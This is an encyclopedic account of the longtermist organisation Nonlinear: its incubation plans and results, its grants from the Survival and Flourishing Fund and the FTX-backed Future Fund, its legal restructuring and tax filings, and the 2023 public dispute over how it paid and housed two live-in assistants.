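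Nonlinear had good reason to think that money was plentiful. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing* had argued in 2021 that funding, particularly for longtermist work, had grown faster than the number of people able to use it. Nonlinear's view that talent was also plentiful was more doubtful. That may have been true of talent in general, but founders were scarce. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, funded by Open Philanthropy, had spent the year to May 2021 testing ways to help people start organisations, including a fellowship and a scheme for matching co-founders. In *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship*, Kagan, Leung and imben agreed that longtermism needed more organisations. Hundreds of people had expressed interest, but only one to three dozen had a strong background in both longtermism and entrepreneurship.

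The project also found fewer developed ideas than it had expected. Most of the people it consulted thought the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out, whereas Nonlinear planned to choose the idea first. The project closed because of staffing problems and some doubt about its direction and value. Its leaders still thought someone should do this work, but warned that it was incredibly difficult and did not want to encourage lots of people to start incubators.

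The Future Fund's money also ran out when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth funded it, collapsed in November 2022. In March 2024, Joey Savoie wrote in *The current limiting factor for new charities* that early-stage funding had become the main constraint on new charities, after four or five years in which it had been a shortage of founders.

Nonlinear had dropped "Fund" from its name by the time it released the Library. A staff member who joined in April 2022 later explained that it wanted to launch projects as well as fund them. In *Three common mistakes when naming an org or project*, Woods and Dawn (2022) argued for vague names that don't tie an organisation to a method or goal, because much of its impact comes from changing strategy when it learns something new. The name "Nonlinear" would still fit if the organisation changed direction. A commenter, Larks, replied that donors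 may want the project they paid for and not "some other random project", so a name that commits an organisation could be an advantage. Another commenter said they had needed to look Nonlinear up the first three times somebody mentioned it.

Nonlinear's purpose had broadened along with its name. The Library's announcement described it as "a meta longtermist organization" concerned with existential risks and risks of extreme suffering. The same staff member said that Nonlinear had gone back and forth between focusing on AI safety and on existential risk more generally.

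### What came of the launch promises

Nonlinear's best-documented grants came 20 months after *Introducing the Nonlinear Fund*, when it offered emergency payments of under $10,000 to people who had been relying on money from the Future Fund before FTX collapsed. The application took less than ten minutes. An intern who worked on the scheme reported that Nonlinear received about 40 applications and approved about ten of the most urgent. Eight applicants had needed an answer within a week. Ten grants of that size come to less than $100,000. The scheme provided quick, useful help but had little to do with Nonlinear's original plan. Nonlinear later closed it and directed people to larger funders.

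The posts on EA Forum's *Nonlinear* page include no RFP of the kind described at launch. The hiring-agency call and Superlinear's bounties came closest. The research is also hard to trace. Nonlinear credited its research team with identifying assistants as one of the best uses for a hiring agency, but the call included no scores or list of rejected ideas. When someone asked on the forum whether the original fund had made any grants or started any organisations, a staff member said a complete list was still being prepared and pointed to a basic one on Nonlinear's website.

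The announcement of EA Houses on 15 April 2022 scored 223 on the forum, far more than the launch post. It is unclear how many people found a room through the service. Nonlinear set up both EA Houses and the Library itself, so High Impact Recruitment is the only independent organisation whose progress from idea to incubation is well documented.

Other incubators also found this work slow. An episode of The Nonlinear Library includes an account by the leader of a Rethink Priorities team that tried to incubate projects on existential risk from AI. In eight months, the organisation spent about two and a half years of staff time. It was running one project itself and had nearly launched another.

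Catalyze Impact, a later non-profit that incubates AI safety organisations, has a stronger record. It helps founders find co-founders, advisers and funders, and its pilot programme produced 11 organisations from more than 200 applicants. Participants estimated that it saved them 11 months on average, although they could only guess how they would have done alone. In autumn 2025 Catalyze Impact was hiring one person to run its incubation programmes and another to find founders for them.

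## Funding, legal status and staff

When Nonlinear launched in March 2021, a single donor, whom Woods did not name, was paying for everything. In a reply under *Introducing the Nonlinear Fund*, she said that future money would come partly from appeals for specific ideas, once Nonlinear had found them, and partly from unrestricted donations by people who trusted its research. Its largest known grant was of the second kind.

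### Grants and gifts

That grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. In 2021, a commenter had named the fund as one of the funders that Nonlinear needed to distinguish itself from. Nonlinear does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) or *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The H1 list may be incomplete, because any recommender in that round could keep a grant off it.

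Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round closed on 28 February 2022. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund expected to distribute $5 million to $10 million by the end of June. The results list a $599,000 grant to Nonlinear from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). It was the third largest of the 32 grants listed and made up about 7% of the roughly $8.7 million total. Tallinn gave it as general support, so Nonlinear could decide how to use it.

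The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Five recommenders each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at every applicant, given how much that applicant had already received. They then discussed and revised these estimates. Tallinn separately estimated how valuable it would be to defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of numbers into suggested grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

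The fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about. In a simplified case, a donor lets two recommenders direct $300,000 each. One gives a small charity $200,000, thinking it could use that much extremely well but would gain little from more. The other sees no promise in the charity and gives it nothing, so the charity still gets $200,000. Nonlinear's grant is therefore good evidence that somebody in the round thought highly of it, but not that most recommenders did. Recommenders could also publicly disown a grant, and none disowned this one.

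According to the EA Forum, the FTX-backed Future Fund gave Nonlinear $250,000 in 2022. At least some of this was apparently for an organisation that Nonlinear was incubating. Pace (2023), in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, reported that organisation's share as $100,000, raised from FTX. Nonlinear told Pace that it had raised $250,000 for the organisation, which equals the entire Future Fund grant. Pace also listed a $15,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2022.

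FTX collapsed that November. In a bankruptcy, creditors can sometimes recover, or "claw back", money the company gave away before it failed, so grantees had to consider whether their grants were safe to spend. When Nonlinear announced its emergency fund, it promised to use only non-FTX money and added that it was undecided about "the ethics and legalities" of spending its own Future Fund grant. Drew Spartz, Emerson's brother, who worked at Nonlinear, wrote in the comments that the emergency payments fell outside the grant's purpose anyway. After talking to lawyers and investors in distressed debt, he was less worried about clawbacks than some people in the community, especially for very small grants, though he said this might change.

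It is unclear what happened to the $250,000. The forum's funding summary from December 2023 still lists it without mentioning a repayment, but a list of grants received wouldn't necessarily record one.

Emerson Spartz was the other main source of funding. Drew Spartz said in November 2022 that Emerson was donating six figures a year and, as far as he knew, had no plans to slow down, although the fall in cryptocurrency prices had hurt his investments. Pace described Emerson's personal wealth, from Dose and the sale of MuggleNet, as Nonlinear's primary funding. Such donations are hard for outsiders to verify, especially if the donor pays an organisation's bills directly.

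### From Spartz Philanthropies to Nonlinear, Inc.

Nonlinear went through three legal arrangements in its first two years. The founders originally planned to run it through Spartz Philanthropies, an inactive charity that Emerson had set up in 2018. In 2021 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked that charity's tax exemption because it had not filed the required paperwork for three years in a row.

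Drew Spartz later said that the charity had filed for an extension, but the IRS overlooked it and the revocation followed automatically. The charity's accountant thought an appeal was very likely to succeed but could take years. An overlooked extension might explain one missing return but doesn't obviously explain three, and Drew's comment didn't address the earlier years.

While the appeal was pending, Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Charity, whose US branch received Tallinn's $599,000. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and passes on donations for a project without its own charitable status. Such arrangements were common in the field. AI Safety Support, AI Safety Camp and the forecasting site Manifold Markets also received grants from Tallinn through Rethink Charity.

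SoonKhen, a former executive director of Rethink Charity USA, confirmed the sponsorship and described it as "Model C", in which the sponsor acts much like a grantmaker. Rethink Charity accepted the money, paid it out according to an agreement and a budget, and monitored progress through reports that Nonlinear submitted. It could check the reports and spending against the budget, but it did not run Nonlinear, which remained a separate project and did not share Rethink Charity's board.

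The appeal took too long, so Drew set up a new company, Nonlinear, Inc., in 2022. The IRS recognised it as tax-exempt in 2023, according to Granted AI's *Nonlinear Inc*. The company's tax filings, republished by the charity data site Siviq, are the best public record of Nonlinear's finances.

| Nonlinear, Inc. | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $644,315 | $717,872 | $35,010 |
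| Total spending | $60,072 | $373,980 | $217,375 |
| Of which grants and similar payments | $53,685 | $301,578 | $47,139 |
| Assets at the end of the year | $551,247 | $913,852 | $757,334 |

Adding the 2022 contributions to Tallinn's grant could count the same money twice, because Rethink Charity may have passed some or all of the $599,000 on to the new company, and the public filings don't name donors. The filings also leave out anything Emerson paid for directly. They show that all donors together gave the company about $35,000 in 2024, so he can't have given it six figures that year.

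Nearly all the grant money in 2022 went to Europe, with $42,883 going to organisations and $10,677 to four individuals. Grants were much larger in 2023, the only year in which the company spent more than $300,000. The company's stated mission, which doesn't mention AI, is to research "high-leverage ideas addressing critical global challenges" and to fund and educate entrepreneurs.

The board consisted of Drew (listed as Andrew, his full first name), president and treasurer; Emerson; and their father, Thomas Spartz, secretary. The filings for 2022 and 2024 report no independent board members and no employees, and they do not list Woods as an officer or director. A small family board is legal and not unusual for a young charity, but it meant nobody outside the family could vote on how the company used other people's donations.

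Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, another compilation of tax data, lists 13 May 2025 as the date the IRS received the returns for all three years. A charity that uses the calendar year normally has to file by 15 May of the following year, or by mid-November with an extension. If Nonlinear, Inc. filed no earlier versions, its return for 2022 was nearly 18 months late even allowing for an extension, and all three returns arrived two days before a third missed deadline could have led to the loss of its tax exemption, as had happened to Spartz Philanthropies.

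### The first staff

The launch post advertised five kinds of work, as jobs or internships, with a deadline of 2 April 2021. Nonlinear wanted research analysts, someone for social media, and a video editor for Robert Miles, the YouTube educator on its advisory panel. It also wanted technical help to automate useful tasks, and gave "an automatic EA podcast" as an example, seven months before it released the Nonlinear Library. The fifth role was an executive assistant to save the founders time, who could work remotely or travel with Woods. She had no fixed home and was spending the winter in the Caribbean and the summer in Europe.

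Woods told commenters that Nonlinear was "being slow on hiring full-timers" because it wanted outside feedback and a more solid strategy first. Emerson worked only part time. This made sense while Nonlinear was still deciding what to do, but it left the research plan without a permanent team to carry it out.

Drew joined full time in April 2022. By the following year, Pace understood that Nonlinear had employed about four remote interns (some unpaid), one remote employee, and two people who lived and travelled with Woods and the Spartz brothers. Those two positions became the subject of a long public dispute.

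### The dispute over working conditions

Ben Pace had managed a shared office for people working on existential risk. Woods and Drew applied to visit it, and Pace heard complaints about how Nonlinear had treated former staff. After what Pace described as 100 to 200 hours of investigation, including interviews with 10 to 15 people, he published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on 7 September 2023. It refers to the two former workers by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. Pace warned at the top that much of the information came from a search for negative material, not from an attempt to give a balanced picture.

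Nonlinear had given its side in a roughly three-hour call before publication. Pace wrote a summary of its position, which Emerson approved as a "Good summary!", and included it in the post. Nonlinear later said it disputed 85 claims, and on 12 December 2023 Woods published a much longer reply, describing the claims in its title as false and misleading.

The dispute over pay was partly about what the two sides had agreed. Pace reported that Chloe had verbally agreed to compensation worth about $75,000 a year. She received $1,000 a month in cash, and Emerson covered rent, groceries and travel. Chloe did not believe this added up to the agreed amount, and Pace believed nobody had kept accounts to check. Alice said she received no salary for her first five months, then roughly $1,000 a month for two months, and about $6,000 after she left.

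Nonlinear replied that it had wanted to give both women fairly standard compensation without negotiating minor financial details as the group moved around the world. It agreed that it had paid Chloe $1,000 a month on top of living costs, and said Alice's total was about $8,000.

They also differed over whether Alice had been an employee. Nonlinear said it first invited her to travel and work alongside the group, then gradually brought her into the organisation after she left another job. According to Pace, Woods had thought of her as an employee since the end of February 2022, but Emerson regarded her mainly as a collaborator and the money she received as a generous gift. Pace wrote that the non-profit never legally employed either woman and that their money came from Emerson personally.

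Pace reported that everyone lived in the same house, often sharing bedrooms, and moved once or twice a month. Alice and Chloe said that Nonlinear refused their requests to live separately, and that they often knew nobody nearby except Woods and the Spartz brothers. Nonlinear answered that the environment was "quite actively social" and that, because travelling can be lonely, it had put a lot of work into inviting visitors and helping with their flights and accommodation. Woods had told Pace in March 2023 that she would not live with employees again.

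Chloe had answered an advertisement for an executive assistant. She and Alice said that they did all the cleaning and tidying in the house because the others considered their time less valuable, and that they found this demeaning. Nonlinear said that Chloe disliked the menial work but that it had hired her to do it. Woods told Pace that Chloe was "fine, just miscast".

The last disagreement was about the organisation that Alice was incubating. She told Pace that she had expected it to make her financially independent, and that she resigned after learning that the organisation's money would stay in Nonlinear's bank account. Nonlinear said that they had discussed 95% control but she wanted total control, which it was not prepared to offer. Neither side pointed to a written agreement in these accounts.

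The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports work to strengthen effective altruism, awarded $73,000 to the hiring agency whose three founders Nonlinear incubated. The fund's website at first listed Nonlinear as the recipient, but after Pace's post a representative explained that the money had gone directly to the agency's own company.

A member of the movement's Community Health team, which handles concerns about people and organisations, had already heard some of the complaints in confidence. She chose not to advise the fund against the grant, because she had no concerns about the three founders and they would not be living with Woods and Emerson. On her advice, the fund required a contract between the founders and Nonlinear that set out their roles, responsibilities and decision-making. This was an easy precaution against the kind of disagreement Nonlinear had just had with Alice. The representative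 said the fund would very probably not have asked for a contract without her advice.

A central argument in Nonlinear's December reply was that readers should not trust Alice's statements. Pace had also heard doubts about her from Nonlinear's staff and a few visitors. But he reported that she had readily shared messages and bank records with him, and that people generally did not question Chloe's word.

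On 19 December, a forum user called TracingWoodgrains criticised the investigation. The critic asked readers to imagine the New York Times spending six months gathering everything negative it could find about effective altruism, paying two of the movement's critics for their time, and presenting its main claims to the movement only a few days before publication. TracingWoodgrains argued that effective altruists would object to that and should have objected here too. The critic said Pace had published plainly false statements that proper fact-checking with Nonlinear would have caught. Because investigators elsewhere routinely take more care, TracingWoodgrains considered this negligence rather than a practical necessity. The critic also saw legal threats as a last defence for people facing damage to their reputations, and compared the result to a mistrial.

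Pace cautioned readers about selective evidence, but that warning could not correct a specific error. A mistrial, however, doesn't decide the case either way. On Nonlinear's early staffing, the two sides' accounts already agreed that it paid the two women small cash sums on top of living costs, that both lived with the people they worked for, and that both left within months. Nonlinear said that the experiment had gone poorly and that it would not repeat it.

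### After 2023

In 2024, Nonlinear, Inc. moved away from the role its founders had planned. Its filing for that year, as republished by Siviq, describes a shift "toward public awareness, education, and general communications" and away from directly supporting technical research. The organization mostly paid for its own projects and said it therefore had less need to raise money. It also gave $40,999 to individuals in the United States and $6,140 to Niagara University, and ran public contests with prizes for work such as essays and book reviews.

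The company still had no employees. Drew worked full time as president for $30,000, Emerson gave about five hours a week without pay, and contractors such as designers and programmers did much of the other work. Most of the year's donations came as a single grant of about $30,000 from Vanguard Charitable, which distributes money for donors who hold accounts with it, so the original donor is not public.

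In 2026 Impala, a database of non-profits, listed Nonlinear, Inc. as tax-exempt, eligible for tax-deductible gifts and absent from the IRS's list of automatic revocations. When Grantable updated its data in September 2026, the latest return was still from 2024, so the filings don't yet cover 2025 or 2026. Nonlinear ended the 2024 filing year with $757,334 in assets and almost no debt. It could have kept spending at its 2024 rate for nearly three and a half years without another donation.
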